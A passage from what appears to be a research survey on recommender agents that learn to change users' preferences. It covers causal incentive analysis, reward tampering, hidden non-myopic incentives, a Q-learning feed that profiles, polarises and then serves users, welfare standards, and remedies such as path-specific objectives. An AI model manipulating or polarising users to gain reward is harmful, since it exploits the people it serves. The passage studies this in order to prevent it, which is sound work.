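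The theorem covers only a single decision, though choosing a whole policy can count as one, and it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. An arrow in the diagram means only that one thing *can* affect another. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) therefore caution in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists.

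A designer can use the diagram to look for a path to remove. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the agent for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The agent then gets no reward for changing the user's opinions, but it is still rewarded for choosing posts that the user would like. This works only if the model predicts what the user would click with their original preferences. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that developers commonly train such models on past user data, which may restore the link between influenced opinions and reward.

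Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a different problem. If someone becomes interested in politics for their own reasons, an outdated model will keep withholding political articles. Other proposals penalise preference shift, cap it with an influence budget, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) does, or exclude from the agent's objective any effects that come from changing users' opinions. A later section compares these proposals.

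### When tampering is learnable and when a policy exploits it

Kasirzadeh and Evans extend the diagram to cover many recommendations. Each one may change the user's hidden interests, which affect later clicks and therefore later reward. They then give two definitions.

User tampering is *learnable* if the agent has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests, meaning that it can affect them and that doing so would increase its expected reward. An agent may never learn to tamper even when tampering is learnable.

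A policy *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect later preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that practically all leading recommenders that use reinforcement learning can learn tampering. Their diagram supports only part of this claim. It allows for an effect on people's interests, but whether that effect increases reward is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between platforms.

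The definition of exploiting is easier to test, because a researcher can train one agent on simulated users who change and another on simulated users who don't. It is also very broad. A chess puzzle recommender that gave people harder puzzles as they improved would probably meet it, although few people would call this manipulation.

User tampering differs from *reward function tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the program that calculates its reward or with the feedback that trains this program. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a small grid world where the agent is meant to collect diamonds but can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard agent does best by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting everything. A recommender that tampers with its users leaves the reward for a click unchanged and changes the user, who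 is part of its environment.

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues treated the suspected influence of social media on users' emotions as a case of tampering with the reward process. This classification determines which remedies will work. Several of their proposed remedies assume that the correct reward settings carry no information about what will happen next in the environment. A user's opinions carry such information, because they affect what the user clicks, and the agent's state is a record of clicks. Deleting the clicks from the record would make the assumption hold, but the agent could not then learn which recommendations succeed. The remedy that might still apply is to reward the agent for predicted clicks, which has the difficulties described above.

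### How far ahead the training looks

An agent has no incentive to accept an early loss in order to change a user if its training ignores later rewards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example in which a system can expose a user to conspiracy theories. The user hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns them into a believer who values each later exposure at +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three.

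When the horizon is longer than two steps, the agent's best policy is to change the user's preferences. If the agent has no fixed end point and doing nothing earns zero reward, changing them is better than doing nothing when the discount factor γ is above 1/2. Training scores each step by the user's reaction at that step, so the user's original preferences lower the agent's total reward only once.

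Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for users who have two possible states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the long-run average reward is higher in the second state than the best the agent can get while the user stays in the first, an agent with a long enough horizon will have an incentive to move the user to the second.

Many deployed recommenders are myopic, which limits the argument. But as earlier sections described, Kuaishou has trained an agent on return visits, and Pinterest gives recommendations credit for behaviour later in the session. Wang and colleagues designed a Pinterest reward for recommendations that lead people to adopt uses of the site beyond their established interests. This may well be good for those users, but it rewards the system for what looks, in the data, like a change in what they want.

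Making an agent myopic doesn't remove every incentive to influence people. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the user's trust in the platform, so a myopic agent will choose it. A longer horizon corrects this, and Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon rules out influence that takes many steps to work or to earn reward, but it also makes the agent ignore the later harm from influence that earns reward immediately.

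### A myopic learner that acts for the future

Making a learner myopic is also harder than it seems. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance, and *revealed* if the learner would learn that behaviour with enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. Designers may unknowingly rely on an incentive staying hidden, then reveal it by changing how they train the system.

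To detect such cases, Krueger and colleagues built a "unit test", a very small problem with a known right answer. The agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, and receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. With γ = 0, the agent should ignore the next reward and defect every time, so cooperation, despite its name, counts as failure in this test. A recommender would fail in the same way if it gave up a click today to make tomorrow's user easier to please.

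An ordinary myopic learner almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, an outer loop that trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts the learning settings. Each learner still had γ = 0 and the same reward table, but with large populations the agents often learned to cooperate.

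One cause is that the outer loop compares results over a longer period than any learner optimises over. A learner that happened to cooperate earlier scores better in this comparison, so the loop copies it. In a control experiment with a different outer loop, which summed the rewards from each interval, cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

The other cause is a correlation that has an effect even when intervals last one step. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is receiving the benefit of that move. Cooperators therefore score well, and the outer loop copies them.

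This correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, with γ = 0 and random exploration 10% of the time. When the agent settles into defecting, most of its defections follow other defections and receive a reward of −1/2. When it settles into cooperating, most of its cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves and receive 0. The estimated values of defecting and cooperating can therefore stay close, although defecting gives a higher reward whatever the previous move was.

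In 10 of 30 runs the agent cooperated most of the time, and such failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. To produce these failures, the researchers gave the agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its first state to "cooperated". Without this kind of start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The experiment shows that the failure is possible, but the one-third rate isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in practice.

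Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates in one copy has moved to another by the next step, so a different learner gets the benefit. With swapping, none of the Q-learning runs failed. Swapping also reduced cooperation under population-based training to nearly the level of the ordinary learner, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

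### A feed that loses its less predictable users

The same researchers also built a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which type of article that user will click on. The prediction determines which article appears at the top. The designers built in two kinds of change:

- *Loyalty* is how likely each type of user is to visit. It goes up or down in proportion to that type's interest in the top article.
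- *Interest* in the top article's topic always grows a little, at the expense of the user type's other interests.

In the main experiment, loyalty changed ten times as fast as interest. The researchers trained groups of 20 networks, with and without the outer loop, and repeated the comparison 20 times. The outer loop selected only for accurate predictions.

With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests drifted faster, and interests moved further overall. After a few hundred steps, the service typically had only one type of user left. Networks in the outer loop caused larger shifts than equally accurate networks outside it when accuracy was above 60%, but smaller shifts when it was below 60%. This suggests that only fairly good predictors could take advantage of the shift.

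The simulation was designed so that users would change. The new finding is that selection for accuracy increased the change, even though the training objective didn't include it. The result held in other versions of the simulation as long as the user types began in roughly equal numbers and loyalty changed faster than interests.

Context swapping didn't help here. The copies of the service developed different audiences, so a network that moved between them faced users it hadn't adapted to. Swapping made learning worse without the outer loop, and with the outer loop it had no significant effect on how far users shifted.

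A company that repeatedly tests versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the best retention is also running a kind of outer loop, whatever the recommender's own horizon. The unit tests give only limited support for worrying about this, because population-based training needed a large population and short intervals to produce non-myopic behaviour in them, while a company typically compares a few versions over weeks. The concern is greater where companies automate the search and try many candidates.

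### A simulated political feed

Even if tampering would increase an agent's total reward, the agent may fail to discover it. Tampering lowers reward at first, the later gain is noisy, and exploration may never produce the right sequence of actions. Kasirzadeh and Evans built their simulation to find out whether a standard algorithm would learn to tamper.

Their agent makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. It keeps six counts, namely how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many of them the user clicked. It never sees the user's probability of clicking, which starts at one of these values:

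| Simulated user | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Opposing articles polarise people in this world. Each time a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Left-wing articles have the same effect on right-wing users' probability of clicking on right-wing articles, while centrists don't change.

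Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning agent with γ = 0.999 on users drawn at random from the five, and then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each type. With left-wing users, the learned policy had three phases:

1. *Profiling.* For roughly the first quarter of the episode, the agent mostly recommended centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses indicated what kind of user it had.
2. *Polarising.* In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked.
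3. *Serving.* In the second half it mostly recommended left-wing articles, which the users now clicked more often than they would have at the start.

Right-wing users got the same pattern with left and right swapped. The agent couldn't polarise the centrist and mostly showed them centrist articles, so it wasn't applying one routine to everybody. The same three phases appeared with users outside the training population, including some with more extreme starting preferences.

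For comparison, the researchers ran two neutral baselines. One recommended articles at random. The other recommended at random for the first third of the episode, then always chose the source with the highest click rate so far. This second rule includes no plan to change users' opinions, but it earned about as much reward as the learned policy.

Kasirzadeh and Evans think the similar reward makes the result more worrying, because several rounds of retraining led to the tampering policy even though a safer policy did about as well. The similarity is also encouraging in one way, because if the same were true of a real platform, the company would lose little by giving up tampering.

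But the simple rule also causes some polarisation. About a third of its random recommendations to a left-wing user are right-wing articles, and these have the same effect on the user as deliberate ones. Suppose that each opposing article multiplies the strong-left user's probability of a left-wing click by 1.1, an invented figure, and that the simple rule settles on the left-wing source after its ten random recommendations.

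| Strategy | Expected clicks |
|---|---|
| Simple rule, if opinions couldn't change | 10.0 |
| Left-wing articles throughout | 12.0 |
| Simple rule | 13.3 |
| Profile for 7, polarise for 8, serve for 15 | 13.8 |
| Polarise for 7, serve for 23, with the user's type known from the start | 18.0 |

With these numbers, the simple rule does nearly as well as the three-phase policy, but about a quarter of its clicks come from polarisation that it causes by accident. The last row suggests that the need for profiling keeps the two so close, because an agent that already knew the user's politics would gain far more from tampering. Real platforms often have long histories of their users, an advantage that a 30-step simulation with a new user each time leaves out.

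### Did the agent find the best policy?

Industrial systems mostly use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the older version, which keeps a table of values, because it "provably converges towards the optimal policy". A deep network might have learned a safe policy even if one that used tampering earned more reward, and they wanted to rule this out.

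The proof doesn't apply to Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. It requires that the state the agent sees and the action it takes together determine the probabilities of what happens next. In the simulation, the user's click probabilities are hidden from the agent, so two users with the same six counts may respond differently. Kasirzadeh and Evans use two such users, Alice and Bob, to explain why the hidden interests matter.

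The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, notes that Q-learning handles small breaches of the Markov requirement well but can oscillate in some simple environments. *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (2021) notes that the usual convergence proofs don't directly apply when the agent has only partial observations, and that even if the values converge, it isn't immediately clear what they mean.

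In *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, Kara and Yüksel (2023) prove that Q-learning converges even in non-Markovian environments under certain conditions, mainly that long-run averages stabilise and that the agent keeps trying every action in every state it sees. However, the values it learns are correct for a different problem from the one it faces, and that problem's probabilities depend partly on how the agent explored.

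In one example, an agent decides when to repair a machine. A hidden fault tends to persist for a while, and repairs fail as long as it lasts. An agent that sees only whether the machine is working learns to repair it whenever it is broken, at a long-run discounted cost of about 1.66. An agent that also sees the machine's previous condition learns to wait until it has been broken for two steps in a row, which lowers the cost to about 1.59. The first agent's values converge, but the resulting policy isn't the best one.

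The political feed probably violates the Markov assumption only mildly. The counts include the number of opposing articles, so for a user of known type they determine how polarised the user has become, apart from the random factor. However, they omit the order of events. Three clicks on left-wing articles are better evidence of a strong-left user if they came before any right-wing articles than if they came after several, but the agent's table treats the two histories as the same. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that Q-learning converges in some partially observed problems, roughly those where histories that look alike to the agent also give its actions the same values. The political feed doesn't strictly meet this condition.

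The finding that a standard algorithm learned to tamper describes what the policy did, so it doesn't depend on the theorem. Retraining gave similar results, which suggests that the finding wasn't a fluke. The experiment can't establish that tampering is the best policy in this environment, or that learning must arrive at it. It also doesn't cover the deep networks that platforms use, and Kasirzadeh and Evans list a deep version as future work.

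### The assumption that opposing views polarise

The agent could only exploit an effect that its designers had built into the simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans base the polarisation rule on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation. The simulation treats this possible effect as a dependable one. Every opposing article pushes the user the same way on average, the effect never wears off, and articles from the user's own side have no effect. The rule also applies to clicks, while the research concerned political views. A person may become more partisan without reading more articles. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that the model is greatly simplified, and say they wanted to find out whether an agent would exploit polarisation where it was possible.

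Krueger and colleagues assumed nearly the opposite, that seeing an article on a topic always increases interest in that topic. Under their rule, showing right-wing articles to a left-wing user would make the user more interested in them, and the three-phase strategy would stop working. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) lists reliance on such assumptions as a limitation of recommender simulations.

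In both simulations, training can find and use whatever influence is available, but the signs of tampering differ. If exposure to opposing views polarises users, a platform could check its records for a distinctive run of articles that the user dislikes followed by a long run of articles that the user likes. If exposure to one kind of article increases interest in it, the agent's best method is to keep recommending that kind, and its records would look just like those of a recommender that was giving people what they already wanted.

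## Measuring welfare when the agent changes what users want

Suppose a music app keeps playing free jazz to someone who likes pop. The listener skips most of it for a few weeks, then starts to enjoy it, and by spring finds their old playlists dull. Whether the app has left this person better off depends on which of their preferences one uses as the standard. There are four obvious candidates:

- *Initial preferences* are the ones the listener had on first opening the app.
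- *Current preferences* move with the listener, so each song counts for what it was worth to them while it played.
- *Later preferences* are the ones the listener ends up with, applied to the whole period, including the weeks of skipping.
- *Uninfluenced preferences* are the ones the listener would have had at each point without the app.

The two-system model avoided this choice because its users want the same things from one visit to the next.

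The table shows whether the agent leaves two more users better off by each standard. The first comes to believe a conspiracy theory because of a feed. The second is a compulsive gambler whose assistant stops showing betting tips. The gambler resents this at first, but later recovers and is glad the tips stopped.

| | Initial | Current | Later | Uninfluenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app creates a taste for jazz | No | Yes, after a bad start | Yes | No |
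| The feed creates a conspiracy belief | No | Yes, after a bad start | Yes | No |
| The assistant brings about a recovery | No | Yes, after a bad start | Yes | No |
| The gambler would have recovered anyway | No | Yes, after a bad start | Yes | Yes, after a bad start |

The first three rows are identical. Most people would welcome the jazz and the recovery but object to the conspiracy belief, and no column matches that judgement.

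One reply is that the gambler wanted to stop all along. *Constructive Alignment* separates a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. If we judge by the gambler's commitment to their family rather than their urge to bet, even their initial preferences favour the assistant. But someone has to decide which layer counts, and the conspiracy believer's preferences may be sincere at every layer.

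Another reply is that the listener's tastes never really changed, and the app only helped them discover what they liked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses this possibility. If people's preferences change only because they learn about their own desires, an agent can aim at the preferences they would have once informed. The paper points out that this approach doesn't cover genuine changes of value, where the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones.

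### Scoring a feed by preferences it didn't create

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) scored the same recommendations by users' current, initial and uninfluenced preferences, then added the three scores together. They wanted platforms to be able to calculate this total before releasing a new recommender, using only the choices users had already made.

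They represent each item and each user's preferences as lists of numbers, x and u, and the item's value to the user is the product uᵀx. Their method then has three steps:

1. Assume a rule for how people choose. Here the probability of picking an item from the displayed list grows exponentially with its value to the user.
2. Train a neural network on past lists and choices. The network estimates the user's next preferences, the choice rule turns the estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the records.
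3. Let the new recommender produce a list, sample a choice from the trained model, add both to the user's history, and repeat. Many such runs give a forecast of where the new recommender would take people's preferences.

The third step relies on the network for histories that no real user has produced, so the method needs records from a variety of past recommenders.

The researchers tested their method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle, all starting near 130°. They adapted an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences and drift towards ones they expect to be easy to satisfy. They also gave the recommender an incentive to shift users' preferences by making users choose less randomly near 80° and 270°, which let it earn more reward from users it had moved there. They trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. On 2,500 others,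 it estimated preferences about as well as exact calculations that used the true rules of preference change.

To estimate uninfluenced preferences, they would ideally have observed someone who could see all the available content and choose freely among it. As a rough approximation, they used the preferences that people develop under random recommendations, although these influence people too. The penalised recommender then maximised

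$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(x_t^\top u_t + x_t^\top u_0 + x_t^\top u_t^{\text{random}}\right)\right]$$

where x_t is the item the user picks, u_t their current preferences, u_0 their initial ones, and the last term uses the preferences from random recommendations. The unpenalised recommender maximised the first term alone. In the main test, both kinds learned directly from the simulated users, and the researchers calculated the scores from the true rules of preference change:

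| Standard | Myopic, unpenalised | Long-horizon, unpenalised | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences under the policy itself | 5.71 | **7.49** | 6.20 | **5.28** |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | **−0.08** | 3.61 | **6.21** |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | **−1.09** | 3.10 | **4.57** |
| Published sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

(The columns add up to within 0.02 of the published sums, a difference that rounding can explain.)

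An engagement maximiser tries to maximise the first row, where the unpenalised long-horizon policy scores highest. The second row scores the same items by what users wanted at the start. The policy scores −0.08 there, so the feed would have been worth nothing to users with their original preferences. The third row is lower still, because under random recommendations users' preferences drift in roughly the opposite direction from where the policy pushed them.

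The penalty raises the long-horizon policy's score by 6.29 when measured by users' initial preferences, and by 5.66 when measured by the preferences they would have under random recommendations. It lowers the score by 2.21, or about 30%, when measured by the preferences users actually have. The researchers call this a slight expense, but a company might disagree, because the live tests described earlier counted improvements of less than 1% as successes. Users' tastes still shifted somewhat under the penalised policy, which served their old tastes better (6.21) than their new ones (5.28). Someone whose tastes had changed for their own reasons might find such a feed frustrating.

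The penalty raises the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. Because the penalised policy was trained on that same sum, the increase shows that the training worked and isn't independent evidence that users were better off. The equal weights are also a choice. If current preferences have a weight of 1 and the other two standards each have the same smaller weight, the penalised policy scores higher once that smaller weight exceeds about 0.18. A reader who cares even moderately about the other standards should therefore prefer it in this simulation. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has defended a similar weighting across a person's past, present and future selves, which *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up as a guide for AI assistants.

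A real platform would have to rely on the learned model for both training and scoring. Policies trained entirely inside the model kept the same order: their true sums were 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. But the model's estimate for the unpenalised policy was 7.17, more than twice the true figure. In this test, a platform could have used the model to choose between two recommenders, but the manipulative one might have passed a fixed safety threshold.

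The penalty also can't distinguish between the three users at the start of this section. The changes in the jazz, conspiracy and recovery cases all move people away from the trusted preferences, so all three lower the score. Carroll and Dragan's team accept that the method will penalise some harmless recommenders. They describe it as staying close to changes they somewhat trust, because nobody can list all the good ones.

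### Eight objectives and where they fail

In the 2024 paper that supplied the previous section's conspiracy example, Carroll and colleagues asked whether any objective handles changing preferences well. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem has one reward function, R. Theirs has a family of them, R_θ, where θ stands for everything in the user's mind that affects their evaluations, and the agent's actions can change θ. Each version of the user can score any step, including steps that the user goes through in another state of mind. An objective adds up the scores for all H steps in a period:

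$$G=R_{\theta}(\text{step }1)+R_{\theta}(\text{step }2)+\dots+R_{\theta}(\text{step }H)$$

The designer has to choose which version of the user's preferences, θ, to use for scoring. Each step can be scored with the θ the user has at that step (current preferences), the θ they started with (initial preferences), or the θ they end with (later preferences).

They worked out the best policy for each objective in several tiny examples. In the conspiracy example, Bob hates conspiracy content until it converts him. In another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. If his assistant encourages him, he becomes one and hates it. In a third, clickbait pleases a trusting user once and then leaves them disillusioned. Where several policies tie for best, the table shows the least desirable one.

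| Which preferences do the scoring | Conspiracy | Poet | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Converts Bob | Leaves Derek alone | Avoids it until the last step |
| Later | Converts Bob | Pushes Derek into poetry until the last step | Avoids it |
| Initial | Leaves Bob alone | Pushes Derek into poetry | Serves it |
| Uninfluenced | Leaves Bob alone | Pushes Derek into poetry | Serves it |
| Current, counting one step only | Leaves Bob alone | Pushes Derek into poetry | Serves it |
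| Current, with no influence allowed | Leaves Bob alone | Leaves Derek alone | Avoids it |
| Every version has a veto | Leaves Bob alone | Leaves Derek alone | Avoids it |

Scoring by later preferences gives the agent the most freedom, because it only has to turn the user into someone who approves at the end. Derek's case is an odd example, in which the agent makes him a poet, then lets him stop at the end so that his ambitious self returns in time to approve of the years of poetry.

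An agent can have reason to change people's preferences even if its objective uses only their initial ones. For example, poetry scores highly under Derek's initial ambition, so the agent keeps him at it and gives his misery no weight. This objective can also lock people into their initial preferences. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theory when the agent learns his preferences, the agent's best policy is to keep him a believer and to draw him back if he ever loses interest. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, since a believer would ask for more of the same.

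The preferences users would have had without the agent share some of these faults. Derek would still long to be a poet if he had never used the assistant, and a user who had never seen clickbait would still be trusting and so would rate it highly.

Another objective, not listed in the table, is to serve one privileged version of the user, such as a calm and fully informed one. This works if the privileged version is the right one, but the designer has to choose it. Derek also shows that the agent can push a user away from that version while serving it.

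The last two rows avoid every failure in the table, but they also rule out good influence. Carroll and colleagues show this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercise, but once she is energised she is glad of the nudges. Her example has the same mathematical structure and numbers as Bob's, so any rule that protects Bob from the conspiracy theory also leaves Diana on the couch, if both begin in their original state. Carroll and colleagues argue that the right behaviour may not be identifiable from the mathematics of the problem, since the designer needs to know whether the change is towards exercise or a conspiracy theory.

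The veto rule is their own proposal, which they call ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"). Let G_θ(π) be the expected total when version θ of the user scores every step under a policy π. The policy passes only if

$$G_{\theta}(\pi)\;\geq\;G_{\theta}(\text{inaction})$$

for every θ that the user could reach. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that it can't improve for any version of the user without making it worse for another. This guarantees that no version would have preferred the agent to do nothing. But doing nothing always passes, and often nothing else does. The gambler who still wants to bet can veto the assistant's help, and the listener who likes only pop can veto the jazz. *Constructive Alignment* makes a similar complaint, that the rule would probably recommend inaction in most real situations.

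It is also unclear what inaction means for a feed, which has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treated ordinary news as the default in the clickbait example but admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. In the 2022 experiment the default was random recommendations, which aren't inaction either.

A defender of current preferences could accept the result for Bob and argue that perhaps the agent should convert him if his later gains outweigh what he loses by being converted. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes one can add up well-being over time and compare Bob's scores before and after conversion on a single scale, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. Letting the original Bob report a larger dislike when he expects the converted Bob's scores to outweigh his own would not fix the objective, because the converted Bob could inflate his scores in return and the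 two would never settle.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples prove that each objective can fail, but are too simple to show how often it would fail with real people. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing even without a theory of which wants count.

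### Removing the reward for changing people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) stop rewarding the agent for changing the user's preferences. They do this to avoid having to rank preferences or judge whether a change was good for the user.

They call part of the agent's environment *delicate* if it is hard to write down a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical to rank them in software at all. Let Z be the delicate part, a an action the agent is considering, and ā a default action. Ordinary training scores the first quantity below, and a *path-specific objective* scores the second:

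$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a,\,Z_{a})\right]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\left[U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})\right]$$

Here U is the total reward, Z_a is how the user's beliefs develop after a, and Z_ā is how they would have developed after the default. In the second expression, the agent gets credit for every effect of a except those that come through the user's beliefs. In the previous section's invented example, users clicked on posts 60% of the time, and ten of those percentage points came through changed opinions. A path-specific objective scores those posts at 50%, below posts that get clicks 55% of the time without changing opinions.

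Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. When the person's position is the delicate state, the agent plans as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

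A path-specific recommender can respond when a user develops a new interest, as long as the designer updates the starting point before each decision. But any change the agent accidentally causes in the user's interests then becomes part of the next starting point.

The designer also has to choose the default, and could freeze the user's current preferences or simulate how they would develop under a trusted policy. These options correspond roughly to the initial and uninfluenced standards, so the designer still partly faces the earlier question of which standard to use. An assistant could still push Derek into poetry, because the reward comes from the poetry itself and the change in his preferences is a side effect.

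To test the method, Farquhar and colleagues used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, in which people become more interested in whatever topic they see. They treated interests as delicate but allowed the agent to influence loyalty, reasoning that a service may try to win loyalty by serving people well. Across 100 runs, three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. The version that simulated a trusted policy did slightly better than the other two, and none increased training time by more than 15%.

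Users' interests still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topic more often. The objective also had no noticeable effect on how loyalty changed, so it does little to stop a service from losing its less predictable users.

The most serious objection is that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if its unintended effects are harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influence from many directions, but say that stability is hard to prove. If the most interesting article for someone is also the one that would radicalise them, an agent with no incentive to radicalise them will still recommend it because it is interesting.

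How much a path-specific objective helps therefore depends on how people change. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's political feed, the agent gave up clicks early on because polarised users would click more later. A path-specific objective would remove its reason to do so. In the news service, where people come to want more of whatever they like and see, the agent would make many of the same recommendations with or without an incentive to change what people want.

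The method also needs a causal model of the user. Scoring an article requires knowing how a person would respond to it if they held the opinions another article would have given them, and nobody can observe the same person in both conditions. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single time step. A simulator can calculate them, but only as accurately as it models how people change. Carroll and Dragan's learned model evaluated the manipulative policy too favourably, which suggests how such a simulator could go wrong.

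*MONA* (2025), a later method, avoids part of this calculation by giving an agent credit only for an action's immediate reward and an overseer's approval of the action. The paper uses the same kind of causal diagram to prove that the agent has an incentive to control the state its action immediately affects but no later states, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control all of them. In a feed, this should remove the agent's incentive to change a user's opinions gradually, but not its incentive to make changes that bring immediate reward. The overseer would still have to decide which preference shifts to approve.

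### Judging the change itself

Bob's and Diana's cases differ only in what the change is and how it came about. In 2025 and 2026, researchers started to look for standards that take these differences into account.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes maximising estimated well-being within several limits. One caps how far and how fast a person's preferences may move compared with a baseline. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, doesn't strongly wish things had gone differently. A third requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind the person's preferences don't grow. The third limit separates the conspiracy believer from the jazz fan, whose cases were identical at the start of the section, because a conspiracy theory typically involves factual errors and a taste for jazz doesn't. The second limit wouldn't separate them, because both are equally content.

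The proposal is weaker on addiction. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough when a person is already on a harmful course. A limit on influence would restrict both an assistant that helps a gambler stop and one that encourages gambling. They allow for other baselines, such as a human tutor in education, and a counsellor might be a suitable one for addiction. They leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits, and they report no experiment.

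Some researchers are trying to gather the evidence such standards would need. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies people whose moral judgements shift over time and argues that a system should follow a considered change of mind but discount random inconsistency. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that detects events that may be related to a person's earlier conversation with a chatbot, then asks the person to evaluate the chatbot's answer again. This would give designers a later judgement to compare with the first, although the conversation may have influenced both.

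*Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers working criteria for labelling real chatbot conversations. A reviewer marks a change of values as distortion only if the user connects it to the chatbot, for instance by saying later that they felt talked into a moral position. This avoids labelling ordinary changes of mind as harm, but it misses influence that people don't notice. In an experiment reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations shifted people's moral judgements for at least 14 days, and the researchers warn that users may be unaware of such influence. Oberman's formal work in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a person's initial preferences to measure what they lose to an AI adviser, and leaves changes in those preferences to future research.

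## Simulated users who develop compulsive use

A person can lose control of their app use without a change in what they want. Someone who would rather sleep than scroll may still be scrolling at two in the morning, because opening the app has become automatic or because they misjudged how the evening would go. Researchers who simulate compulsive use give the user a fixed set of rewards, and experience changes only the user's estimates of where to find them. The researchers therefore don't have to choose between earlier and later preferences when judging the user's welfare. They consider a user worse off if the user collects less reward in the long run than they could have.

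The simulated users are therefore reinforcement learners too. They acquire the impulses they act on, whereas the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model acted on the same impulses at every visit.

### A habit learner and a planner

Addiction researchers often combine two kinds of learner in one simulated person. A *model-free* learner, which represents habit, keeps a score for each action in each situation and adjusts it a little after each result. It needs little computation, but its scores are slow to correct. A *model-based* learner, which represents planning, builds a map of which actions lead where and uses it to work out consequences before acting. It needs more computation but adapts quickly when the map changes.

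Fiore, Ognibene and colleagues (2018), in *A Multilevel Computational Characterization of Endophenotypes in Addiction*, combined the two values of an action a in a situation s as follows:

$$Q_{MX}(s,a)=\beta\,Q_{MB}(s,a)+(1-\beta)\,Q_{MF}(s,a)$$

The number β is the weight on planning, so a person with β = 1 only plans and a person with β = 0 acts only on habit. The simulated person takes the action with the highest combined value 90% of the time and a random action otherwise.

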